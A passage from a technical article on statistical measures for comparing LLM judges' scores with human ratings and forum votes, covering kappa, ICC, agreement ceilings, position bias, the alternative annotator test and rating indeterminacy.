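|---|---|
| Raw agreement (exact matches) | 0 |
| Kappa | −0.14 |
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations | 1 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.67 |
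| Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences | 0.64 |
| Intraclass correlation, single rater | 0.71 |

Raw agreement and ordinary kappa treat a near miss as no better than a wild one. The Pearson correlation has the opposite fault. With x for the human scores, y for the model's, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, the formula is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Subtracting each judge's own average removes the two-point error before the comparison begins.

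The other three measures fall in between. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

Weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the difference between the two scores (linear weights) or by the square of that difference (quadratic weights). In the example, every post has a quadratic penalty of 4. If we paired the human and model scores at random, the average penalty would be 12, so weighted kappa is 1 − 4 ÷ 12 = 0.67. Weighted kappa suits scales with a few ordered steps, such as 1 to 5.

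Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Alpha differs from kappa mainly in that it calculates the expected disagreement from everyone's scores pooled together. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits a panel whose members each rated only some of the posts. Researchers can choose how to penalise disagreements, and they need to report their choice because it affects the result. With two judges, two labels and plenty of items, alpha is usually close to kappa. For the 200 posts, alpha is 0.309.

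The intraclass correlation, or ICC, splits the variation in scores into differences between items, differences between raters and a remainder. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use this version, which counts a constant error as disagreement:

ICC = (I − E) ÷ [I + (k − 1)E + (k ÷ n)(R − E)]

Here n is the number of items and k the number of raters. I, R and E are the mean squares (a standard measure of variation) for the items, the raters and the remainder. In the example, I and R are both 10 and E is 0, so the ICC is 10 ÷ (10 + 0.4 × 10) = 0.71. This version measures how reliable a single rater's scores are. A second version measures the reliability of the average of all k raters' scores and gives 0.83 for the same data. If a paper reports only "ICC", readers can't tell which version it used.

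The ICC also depends on how much the posts' scores differ. If people had scored the five posts 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, and the model had again added two points to each, the ICC would fall from 0.71 to 0.20. The model's errors would be the same size, but larger relative to the differences between the posts. Reporting the average error as well is therefore useful, because it is two points in both cases.

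These differences between measures also arise in practice, as in Pradhan and colleagues' legal data. Llama 2 70B matched the human score exactly on only 26% of items, about the rate expected from random guessing on a four-point scale, and its kappa was 0.07. Its Spearman correlation, which compares only the order, was 0.68. GPT-4o matched on 56%, with a kappa of 0.35 and a Spearman correlation of 0.73. Llama was therefore nearly as good as GPT-4o for ranking search results, but not for applying a pass mark. Both models are old, but newer ones can also consistently score too low or too high.

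Han and colleagues put 54 model judges through two tests. A judge first had to reach a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of the three human annotators' scores, and 36 did. Its average kappa with the annotators then had to be similar to or higher than the annotators' kappas with each other, and 27 of the 36 passed. To show why both tests are needed, Han and colleagues describe an imaginary judge that gives scores that are too low. Its correlation is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45.

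None of the real judges looked like this. The 36 that passed the first test had kappas between 0.71 and 0.81, and the judges with the highest correlations generally had the highest kappas too. Perhaps this is because the annotators could only give 0, 0.5 or 1, which left little room for a small constant error. The cutoff for the second test is uncertain because it depends on the standard deviation of the human kappas, and three annotators form only three pairs. Han and colleagues call four of the judges "super-consistent", but their kappas of 0.804 to 0.813 are barely above the human average of 0.801.

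### Rankings and vote counts

Karma has no upper limit, and a few posts get far more of it than the rest, so those posts can dominate the Pearson correlation. Suppose five posts have 10, 20, 30, 40 and 500 karma, and a model scores them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 9. The model puts the first four in exactly the wrong order, but the Pearson correlation is 0.89 because it gives the most popular post the highest score. Taking the logarithm of karma first reduces the correlation to 0.71.

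Spearman's correlation avoids this problem, because it is the Pearson correlation calculated on ranks (first, second, third and so on), and here it is 0. Kendall's tau counts pairs:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs = (4 − 6) ÷ 10 = −0.2

A model that scores hundreds of posts from 1 to 10 will give many of them the same score. Tau-b, a common version of Kendall's tau, adjusts for such ties by dividing by √(pairs with different votes × pairs with different model scores) instead of by the total number of pairs.

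A weakness of rank correlations is that misordering hundreds of posts with similar karma can lower them as much as seriously misjudging a few very good or very bad posts.

Where the human reference has two labels and the model gives scores, a researcher can use AUROC, as Goyal and colleagues did for Reddit comments:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of a good and a poor post

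The 200 posts form 160 × 40 = 6,400 such pairs. The model put 2,175 in the right order and 375 in the wrong one, and gave the same label to both posts in the other 3,850. Its AUROC is therefore 0.64, while the judge that always answers "good" scores 0.50. Unlike kappa, AUROC doesn't change with the share of good posts, so the judge that is right about 90% of each kind scores 0.90 in both collections. For the same reason, most of the posts a judge calls poor may be good even when its AUROC is high. AUROC also doesn't show whether all the scores are too high. When the labels come from votes, it depends on where the researcher draws the line between good and poor, and leaving out the posts in the middle, as Goyal and colleagues did, makes the task easier.

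Pairwise ranking error is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the wrong order. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) applies it to pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. For these pairs it equals 1 minus AUROC, except that the paper counts a tie as a full error instead of half an error. The model in the 200-post example has an error of 0.66 if ties count as full errors and 0.36 if they count as half. A judge that gives only two labels tends to score badly under the stricter rule.

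Plain ranking error also treats every wrongly ordered pair alike. For a set of human-rated arguments, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, weight each error by the difference between the human scores:

weighted ranking error = sum of the human differences for wrongly ordered pairs ÷ number of pairs

If people score two arguments 0.45 and 0.43, a model that reverses them receives a penalty of 0.02, the difference between the scores, and one that scores them equally receives 0.01. Reversing a pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.8. This weighting makes sense when small differences between human scores are mostly noise, but the result is hard to interpret without a baseline. In one study, a random judge scored 0.173, not 0.5, and the best model scored 0.080. For votes, using differences in the logarithm of karma would stop a single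 very popular post from dominating the result.

| Human reference | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no labels | Kappa | The four counts and raw agreement |
| Yes/no labels, where the model gives scores | AUROC | The share of good items and the cut-off |
| Scores with a few steps | Kappa with quadratic weights | Raw agreement and average error |
| Scores on a fine scale | ICC | Average error and a rank correlation |
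| Scores from a panel with gaps | Krippendorff's alpha | The penalty for disagreements |
| Rankings | Spearman's correlation or Kendall's tau | The number of ties |
| Vote counts | A rank correlation or weighted ranking error | The result for pairs far apart in votes |

### An audit of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges from nine providers, the newest released in March 2026. They used 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons with human preferences, 350 JudgeBench items where one answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 RewardBench pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. They switched off or limited the models' reasoning, so the same models might do better in normal use.

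On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.85 and their kappas from 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 0.33 to 0.41 lower than its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad.

Chance agreement explains only part of this gap. When ties count, guessing on MT-Bench matches the human vote about a third of the time. Correcting for this turns a raw agreement of 0.85 into (0.85 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 0.78, but the audit's kappas are around 0.48. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. Norman and colleagues excluded pairs that people had called a tie from raw agreement, but they seem to have included them in kappa. In the original MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues, counting ties lowered GPT-4's agreement with people from 85% to 66%. With a chance level of one third, 66% gives a kappa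 of 0.49, close to the audit's figures. Roughly half of the gap would then come from including ties and half from correcting for chance.

People agreed with each other on 63% of the first questions in the MT-Bench study when ties counted, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 under the same assumption. Most of the 21 judges had kappas close to that, so their scores aren't evidence that they are poor judges either.

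The gap was smaller on the other sets, averaging about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues suggest they raise it. In the example with the 90% judge, chance agreement was 0.50 with balanced labels and 0.82 with unbalanced ones. With two equally common labels, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so the gap equals the share of items on which the judge disagrees with the label, and it shrinks as judges get better.

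The judges' ranks also changed from one set to another. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three, and Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Small changes in rank mean little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differed by less than 0.01 in kappa on average, but Llama's drop reflects a large gap in accuracy. It chose the correct answer on 66% of JudgeBench items, where guessing would get about half, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it on 96%. On MT-Bench, their raw agreement with people was almost the same, at 84% and 85%. A judge can therefore match people's preferences about as well as the best models and still be much worse at recognising a correct answer.

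### Presentation order and grading scale

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues measured how much answer order affects a judge's verdict, using pairs of similar answers from the same chatbot. When they swapped the order, GPT-4 kept its verdict on 65% of pairs and Claude v1 on 24%. The test was hard because even a person might see no difference between some of the answers.

Norman and colleagues found that several newer judges still favoured answers in one position, and that repeating a test doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges they tested for consistency, with an alpha of 0.992 between repeated runs on MT-Bench. But it chose its favoured position about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Swapping the answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a smaller position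 bias, while Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 4% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 2% on JudgeBench. The high repeatability isn't surprising, because Norman and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output.

Presentation order can also make kappa uninformative. The standard way of loading RewardBench puts every preferred answer first, so the human verdict is always "first". The agreement expected by chance then equals the raw agreement, and kappa is 0 for every judge, however good. When Norman and colleagues put the answers in random order, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

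The grading scale matters too. Li and colleagues asked 12 graduate students and six models to score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The items came in equal numbers from six existing collections, on subjects such as toxicity, moral choices and summary quality. The researchers compared the average human score with the average model score.

| Scale | ICC between people and models | Average error, as a share of the scale |
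|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a 0 to 5 scale works best overall, but the case for it is weak. The 0 to 10 scale had the highest ICC on MT-Bench, and the 0 to 100 scale had the highest on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. When they reran Gemini 2.5 Flash at four temperatures, its ICC on the 0 to 100 scale varied between 0.70 and 0.78, more than the scales in the table differed from each other. The table's figures are also for the average of six models, and on the 0 to 5 scale single models ranged from 0.60 for Mistral 7B to 0.82 for GPT-4o.

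Changing the scale can change a model's judgements. If it only stretched or shrank the numbers, each model's scores on the three scales would match almost perfectly after conversion. The average ICC between a model's scores across the scales was about 0.95 for toxicity, but 0.74 for MT-Bench answers, and only 0.48 for Mistral on MT-Bench. Results from studies that used different scales may therefore not be comparable, especially for open-ended writing.

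Pooling different kinds of items can mislead. In the same data, the overall ICC on the 0 to 5 scale was 0.853, but it was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.517 for MT-Bench. The models' average error was smaller for summaries than for toxicity (0.100 against 0.130), yet the ICC was much lower (0.582 against 0.862). This could happen if people gave most of the summaries similar scores, as in the example where the ICC fell to 0.20.

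### What a report of agreement should state

The way ties are handled can change the comparison between judges as well as the overall agreement rate. When Zheng and colleagues left ties out of the Chatbot Arena data, Claude agreed with people almost as often as GPT-4 did (84% against 87%). When they counted ties, Claude agreed much less often than GPT-4 (53% against 64%). Claude changed its verdict more often than GPT-4 when they swapped the order of the answers, and leaving out the resulting ties hid much of this inconsistency.

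Abstentions, where a judge answers that it can't assess an item, require a similar choice. Rao and Callison-Burch work through 100 items on which the people and the judge could each answer "met", "not met" or "cannot assess". Dropping every item on which either abstained leaves 70 items, with a raw agreement of 0.71 and a kappa of 0.42. Treating abstentions as "not met" gives 0.70 and 0.39, and keeping them as a third label gives 0.60 and 0.37.

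The best way to handle abstentions depends on what the measure is for. Dropping them shows how the judge does on items that both the judge and people answered, which are probably the easier ones. Treating them as "not met" makes sense if the judge's users would do the same. Keeping them as a label shows whether the judge abstains on the same items as people. A judge that abstains on 40% of posts may look excellent on the rest, so readers need to know how often it abstained.

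Averaging agreement over several criteria can hide poor agreement on one of them, just as averaging over several kinds of item can. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of a judge with a kappa of 0.9 on a common, easy criterion and 0.2 on a rare, hard one. The average of the two is 0.55, but pooling all the verdicts gives about 0.85, because most of them are on the easy criterion.

To let readers interpret and check its results, a report should state:

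- what the model was asked, on what scale, and how the researchers turned votes into labels or scores, including any cut-off;
- which posts they included and how many, and the share with each label or the spread of the scores;
- the exact measure, such as "ICC for a single rater, absolute agreement" or "kappa with quadratic weights", and whether it compares the model with individual people or with their average;
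- the full table of counts for labels, or a plot of the model's scores against the votes;
- how many ties, abstentions and unusable answers there were, on both sides, and what the researchers did with them;
- whether they showed answers in both orders, how often the verdict changed, and how many times they ran the judge;
- results for a judge that guesses or always gives the commonest answer, and for people compared with each other where that is possible;
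- separate results for each criterion and each kind of post, and how the researchers combined them;
- an interval for the main result, calculated by resampling whole posts when the judge gave several verdicts on each, because a single misreading can affect all the verdicts on a post.

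## How much agreement the human scores allow

A judge that knew the exact quality of every post would still disagree with human raters, because people's ratings contain errors. A rater may be tired, skip a paragraph or grade more strictly after reading an excellent post. A correlation of 0.8 between a model judge and a panel could therefore be disappointing if the raters were careful, but close to the best possible if they were careless. Researchers tell these cases apart by estimating the agreement ceiling, the highest agreement that could be expected from a perfect judge.

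### Deriving the ceiling

The standard calculation treats each rating as the sum of two parts:

rating = true score + error

The true score is the average rating a post would get from an unlimited number of similar raters. It may differ from the post's quality, because the raters may share a bias.

Suppose one rater's scores have a variance of 1 across posts, with 0.4 coming from differences in true scores and 0.6 from error. The rater's reliability is then 0.4. If two such raters make unrelated errors, their scores have only the true scores in common, so the correlation between them is also 0.4. Researchers can use this correlation to estimate a single rater's reliability, even though nobody can observe true scores directly.

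Averaging several people's ratings cancels out some of the errors. With three raters, the variance of the average error falls from 0.6 to 0.2, while the variance of the true scores stays at 0.4. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result for any number of raters, k, from the reliability of one rater, r:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r] = 3 × 0.4 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.67

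This is also the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of three. A perfect judge should do better than a second panel, because its scores contain no errors. Its scores are the true scores, with a variance of 0.4, and the panel's averages have a variance of 0.6. The two share only the true scores, so their covariance is 0.4:

ceiling = 0.4 ÷ √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.82

The ceiling for a panel of any size is the square root of its reliability, which for this panel is √0.67 = 0.82. Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling corrects it for the raters' noise. If a model's scores correlate at 0.49 with the average of the three raters, the corrected correlation is 0.49 ÷ 0.82 = 0.60. This estimates the model's correlation with the average of an unlimited number of similar raters.

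The table shows what would happen if researchers tested the same model against panels of different sizes.

| Raters | Reliability of their average | Ceiling | Expected correlation for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

Without the correction, a model tested against ten raters could look much better than an equally good one tested against a single rater. The correction only accounts for noise, which explains the difference between 0.49 and 0.60 in this example. The difference between 0.60 and 1 must have another cause.

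A corrected correlation is also less certain than it looks. With 100 posts, the 95% interval around 0.49 runs from about 0.32 to 0.63, and dividing by the ceiling widens it to about 0.40 to 0.77. This interval also assumes that the reliability of a single rater is exactly 0.4. If it were 0.2, the corrected correlation would be 0.75, and if it were 0.6, it would be 0.54. It is therefore best to report the observed correlation and the reliability alongside the corrected figure.

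### Estimating the ceiling from real ratings

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that every item has the same number of ratings and that raters are equally noisy on all items. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, gives a method that needs neither assumption. It estimates the noise in each item's average rating by dividing the variance of that item's ratings by their number, then takes the mean across items:

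ceiling = √[(variance of the average ratings − mean noise) ÷ variance of the average ratings]

In the example with three raters, this is √[(0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6] = 0.82, as before. Cumlin suggests using at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

To test the method, Cumlin split the raters in each of four datasets into halves. If the method works, the square of the ceiling estimated from one half should match the correlation between the halves. The two figures were 0.798 and 0.801 for one set of speech recordings, and 0.734 and 0.728 for film ratings. The match was worse for a second set of speech recordings (0.258 and 0.297). A standard intraclass correlation gave 0.898 for the films, which was far too high, probably because some films had five ratings and others had hundreds.

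*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives an equivalent formula from the number of ratings per item and their variance. According to the paper, a system close to the ceiling probably has little room for real improvement, even if its correlation is well below 1.

Cumlin also shows how the ceiling helps to explain a weak result. The program DNSMOS Pro predicts how people will rate the sound quality of speech. In the test, five people had rated each recording. The last column gives the program's correlation divided by the ceiling.

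| Recordings | Correlation with people | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Clean | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| With bursts of distortion | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The program did much worse on recordings with bursts of distortion. Part of the drop came from less reliable ratings, but the figure is still low after correcting for this, so the program probably has a real weakness there.

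The ceiling depends on the items as well as the raters. Suppose a researcher kept only posts of similar quality, so that the variance of the true scores fell from 0.4 to 0.1 while the raters made the same errors. The ceiling for three raters would fall from 0.82 to 0.58. A ceiling estimated on a varied set of posts is therefore too high for a test that uses only popular ones.

### When raters' errors are not independent

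The formulas assume that one rater's errors are unrelated to another's. If raters copy each other, they agree more closely without becoming more accurate, so the estimated ceiling is too high.

Suppose the three raters can see each other's scores, and half of their error variance (0.3 of the 0.6) becomes error they all share. The correlation between two raters rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.875 and a ceiling of 0.94. But averaging doesn't remove the shared error, so the average has a variance of 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. Only half of that variance reflects the original true scores. A perfect judge would therefore correlate with the average at √0.5 = 0.71 and look seriously flawed against the ceiling of 0.94.

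Some researchers let raters see each other's scores. For SummEval, a widely used collection of machine-written summaries, three experts rated the summaries in two rounds and could see each other's first-round scores during the second. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that the experts' Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The increase may have come partly from experts correcting mistakes and partly from deferring to colleagues. Either way, the second-round scores are no longer independent, so the formulas probably overstate their reliability.

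Herding gives forum votes the same problem. A few lucky early upvotes could influence later voters. If a researcher then measured the reliability of the votes by splitting each post's voters into two random halves and comparing the shares of upvotes, the halves would agree partly because of that luck. A model that failed to predict the luck would look worse than it was.

A large number of votes makes this error easy to miss. Suppose any two voters' verdicts correlate at only 0.05. For 100 voters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.84 and a ceiling of 0.92, which looks excellent. But if even a small part of that 0.05 comes from herding, adding voters amplifies it along with the true score.

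The music experiment by Salganik and colleagues provides a better measure of reliability, because the correlation between two of its eight worlds shows how much of a song's popularity would recur if events started again. Nobody can rerun a forum's history, but a researcher who wants a trustworthy ceiling on agreement can ask several people to rate a sample of posts without seeing the karma or each other's ratings.

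The correction also assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. A model trained on the same ratings may have learned some of the raters' random mistakes, and could then exceed the ceiling without being a better judge.

### Comparing the model with people

Researchers can avoid some of these formulas by checking whether the model agrees with people as closely as people agree with each other. This works with any measure of agreement, but the comparison has to be fair.

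Suppose each person labels 80% of posts correctly as good or poor and makes independent mistakes. Two people then agree on 68% of posts, since both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. The majority vote of three such people is right on 90%. A model that is also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, agrees with that majority on 74% of posts. This looks better than the 68% between people, although the model is no more accurate than they are. A model that is right only 73% of the time would agree with the majority on 68% of posts and so appear to match them.

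*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* compares its model judges with five experts. The judges had kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 with the experts' majority label, within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. This is good evidence that the judges were usable, but it does not show that they were as good as a single expert, because a majority label is less noisy than one expert's label. It would be fairer to compare each expert with the majority of the other four, and the model with that same majority.

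### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this fairer comparison into a statistical test. It requires at least three people and, as a rule of thumb, 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, check whether the model or that person is closer to the ratings of the remaining people.
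2. Calculate the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, called ε (epsilon).
4. Repeat this for every person, adjusting for the fact that several tests give more chances of a false positive.
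5. Pass the model if it wins against at least half of the people.

For example, suppose that on 100 posts the model is closer than the left-out person on 20, the person is closer on 24, and they tie on 56. The model's share is 0.76 and the person's is 0.80. With ε = 0.2, the test requires evidence that the model's share is above 0.60, and that evidence is strong (p ≈ 0.01). With ε = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.70 and the evidence is too weak (p ≈ 0.18). If the results for the other people were similar, the model would pass the test with ε = 0.2 and fail it with ε = 0.1.

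The allowance, ε, reflects that models are cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, so the test is most lenient when the model replaces the most expensive people. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. A model that passes with ε = 0.2 may be a sensible replacement given its cost, even if it is a somewhat worse judge. Setting ε to 0 tests whether the model is better than people.

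Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o passed on six datasets. Its results show why a raw score means little without a human comparison. On a task with 16 possible labels for how two words are related, GPT-4o matched the majority on only 38% of items but passed, because people agreed with each other on only 33%. On ratings of skin lesions, its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with people's, but it failed because people were much more consistent.

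No model passed on MT-Bench with a plain prompt, although Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people there about as often as people agreed with each other. These results don't necessarily conflict. A model passed only if there was statistical evidence that it was good enough, and this version of MT-Bench had three annotators, who labelled about 82 items each on average. A failure therefore doesn't prove that a model is a worse judge than people, since there may have been too little evidence.

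The test can also reward a model for often giving the most common rating. In the SummEval data, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency with the source article. Calderon and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, a small model, did very well on this criterion because it also gave mostly top scores, while larger models gave the top score only about 30% of the time. Yet Mistral's scores across all four criteria correlated at only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare ratings.

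### A newer version of the test

The original test compares the model with particular people, so it doesn't suit datasets where many people each rated a few items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test so that it only needs several ratings per item. The adapted test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the model's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10% and this result is statistically significant. For example, if the alpha between people is 0.6, their disagreement is 0.4, so the alpha with the model included must stay above 0.56.

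Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 95, though trying several methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method.

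The task mattered more than the model. All 11 models passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about persuasion. The alpha between people on that dataset was 0.31, and replacing one person with a model reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.18. The people agreed modestly about what was persuasive, and the models didn't share their view. The persuasion result is more relevant to forum posts than the restaurant result, but it doesn't show whether the people or the models were better at recognising a good argument.

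One image dataset had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picked accurate models. The people were right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. The test therefore works well when people are usually right.

The test works badly when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when alpha between people was below 0.1, because random answers do little harm to ratings that are already close to random. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Neither version of the test works on karma totals, because both need the individual ratings behind each total.

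### Items with more than one defensible rating

The calculations so far treat disagreement between people as noise, but raters may also disagree because the question has more than one reasonable interpretation. A post might make an original argument but support it with weak evidence. If the question is just "Is this a good post?", a careful reader could defend either answer. Adding more raters would then estimate precisely how popular each interpretation is, without showing which one the researcher meant.

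Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. They distinguish between a forced choice, where a rater has to pick one answer, and a response set, where the rater selects every answer that could reasonably apply. They argue that people and models may find the same answers reasonable but choose differently when they can give only one.

Imagine that 100 people judge whether a comment is toxic. Thirty think only "yes" is reasonable, 30 think only "no" is, and 40 think both are. If those 40 choose "no" when forced to pick, the result is 30 votes for "yes" and 70 for "no", and the gold label becomes "not toxic". Now suppose two models answer the same question many times:

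| | Only "yes" reasonable | Both reasonable | Only "no" reasonable | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% yes, 70% no |
| Model A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% yes, 30% no |
| Model B | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% yes, 70% no |

Model A's judgement of the comment matches the people's, but it picks "yes" when both answers seem reasonable. On forced choices, it disagrees with them and model B matches them perfectly. Suppose a moderator wants to remove any comment that at least half of readers could reasonably call toxic. Seventy per cent of the people accept "yes" as an answer, so the comment should be removed. Model A would remove it and model B would keep it, so a test based on forced choices would have selected the wrong model for this job.

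Collecting more forced choices doesn't solve the problem. The people's 30–70 split could come from the response sets in the table's first row or from those of model B, and Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone aren't enough to distinguish such cases. The exception is when the question includes an instruction for raters who find several answers reasonable, such as to choose "maybe".

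In experiments with nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected with the usual tests performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge on a toxicity task when measured against response sets, but came seventh when measured against forced choices.

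These figures depend on an assumption about how often a person who gave one answer would also have accepted the other, because the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values based on how the models behaved. The models differed widely. On one task about the fluency of summaries, the estimated chance that a model giving the negative answer would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. People may differ less from the models than the larger values imply, in which case the loss from using forced choices would be smaller.

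If people would rarely accept a second answer, a simpler remedy also works fairly well. Researchers can compare the full distribution of people's forced choices, such as 30% "yes" and 70% "no", with the model's distribution instead of using only the majority label. In the experiments, the best measure of this kind was nearly as good as response sets until the chance that a person would also accept the other answer reached about 20% to 30%.

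For new studies, Guerdan and colleagues recommend including instructions for borderline cases in the question, or using response sets where such instructions are impossible. Where forced choices already exist, collecting both a forced choice and a response set for each item in a small sample (100 pairs in their experiments) can recover much of the missing information. In a study of forum posts, asking separately about originality and evidence, instead of overall quality, could also remove some of the ambiguity.

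### Splitting items by how far people agree

A single agreement figure combines posts on which everyone agrees with posts on which people are divided, so a model can look as good as people on the whole set while making mistakes on the clear cases.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, separated the two. In one dataset, five people read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers grouped the pairs by how many people chose the most common answer, then compared that answer with the most common one from 20 runs of Claude 3 Sonnet. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

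| Sentence pairs | Share of the data | Between people | Model with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems to agree with people slightly more than they agree with each other. But on the pairs where all five people gave the same answer, its raw agreement with them was 89%. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that a model appears to match the human majority largely because of the items on which people disagree.

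They demonstrate the effect with randomly generated labels. Suppose two people give opposite answers to a yes/no question. Their agreement on that item is 0%, but any third answer must match one of them, so even a random judge agrees with each person 50% of the time on average. A collection with enough disputed items can therefore make a useless judge look as good as people.

However, the gap between 1.00 and 0.83 in the table exaggerates the model's weakness. The researchers selected those pairs because the five people agreed, so their agreement had to be perfect. A sixth person would probably have differed from them on a few pairs too. The selection also partly explains the low agreement between people in the other groups. It would be fairer to form the groups from some people's ratings, then compare the model with people whose ratings weren't used to form them.

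Splitting the items by how much people agree is still useful because it shows which disagreements with the model deserve attention. If five people independently call a post badly argued and the model gives it top marks, the model has probably made a mistake, although all five could share a bias. If the people split three to two, the side the model takes is weak evidence of its ability.

### Reliable raters can measure the wrong thing

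These methods can show whether a model agrees with human ratings less than the noise in those ratings allows, but not whether the raters measured quality. A bias that all the raters share counts as part of the true score. If they all give longer explanations higher marks, as people tended to do in the forecasting tournaments, adding raters measures that preference more precisely. This raises the ceiling on agreement and makes a model that ignores length look worse.

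Narayanan describes a real case in which two panels rated the same summaries. Each panel had a reliability of about 0.8, but their average ratings were almost unrelated. Correcting for noise would suggest that both panels were sound references, even though they can't both be good measures of the same thing.

The tests of whether a model can replace people have the same limit. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge in their test always gives the majority label or, for numerical scores, the average rating. A model that noticed a flaw most of the people had missed would score lower for it. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the model shares with people.

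## What comparisons with votes have found

Studies comparing language model judgements with human votes have found agreement ranging from barely better than guessing to a correlation of 0.82. In some studies the models judged quality, and in others they predicted votes. The texts ranged from one-line comments to essays of several thousand words.

### Quality scores and karma

In Brooks and Botas's study of the Effective Altruism Forum, the simplest prompt asked the model to rate a post's "holistic epistemic quality". "Epistemic" here refers to how well a post helps readers know what is true. A more careful version added a rubric and context from related earlier posts.

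Botas gave the simple prompt to several models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and found that the stronger models' scores correlated more closely with karma. With GPT-5-mini, the more careful prompt also produced a higher correlation than the simple one. The write-up shows the correlations in charts but doesn't give their values in the text. It also doesn't estimate how reliable karma is, so it's unclear how close the scores came to the agreement ceiling. Botas thinks they haven't reached it, because the correlation still rises with stronger models.

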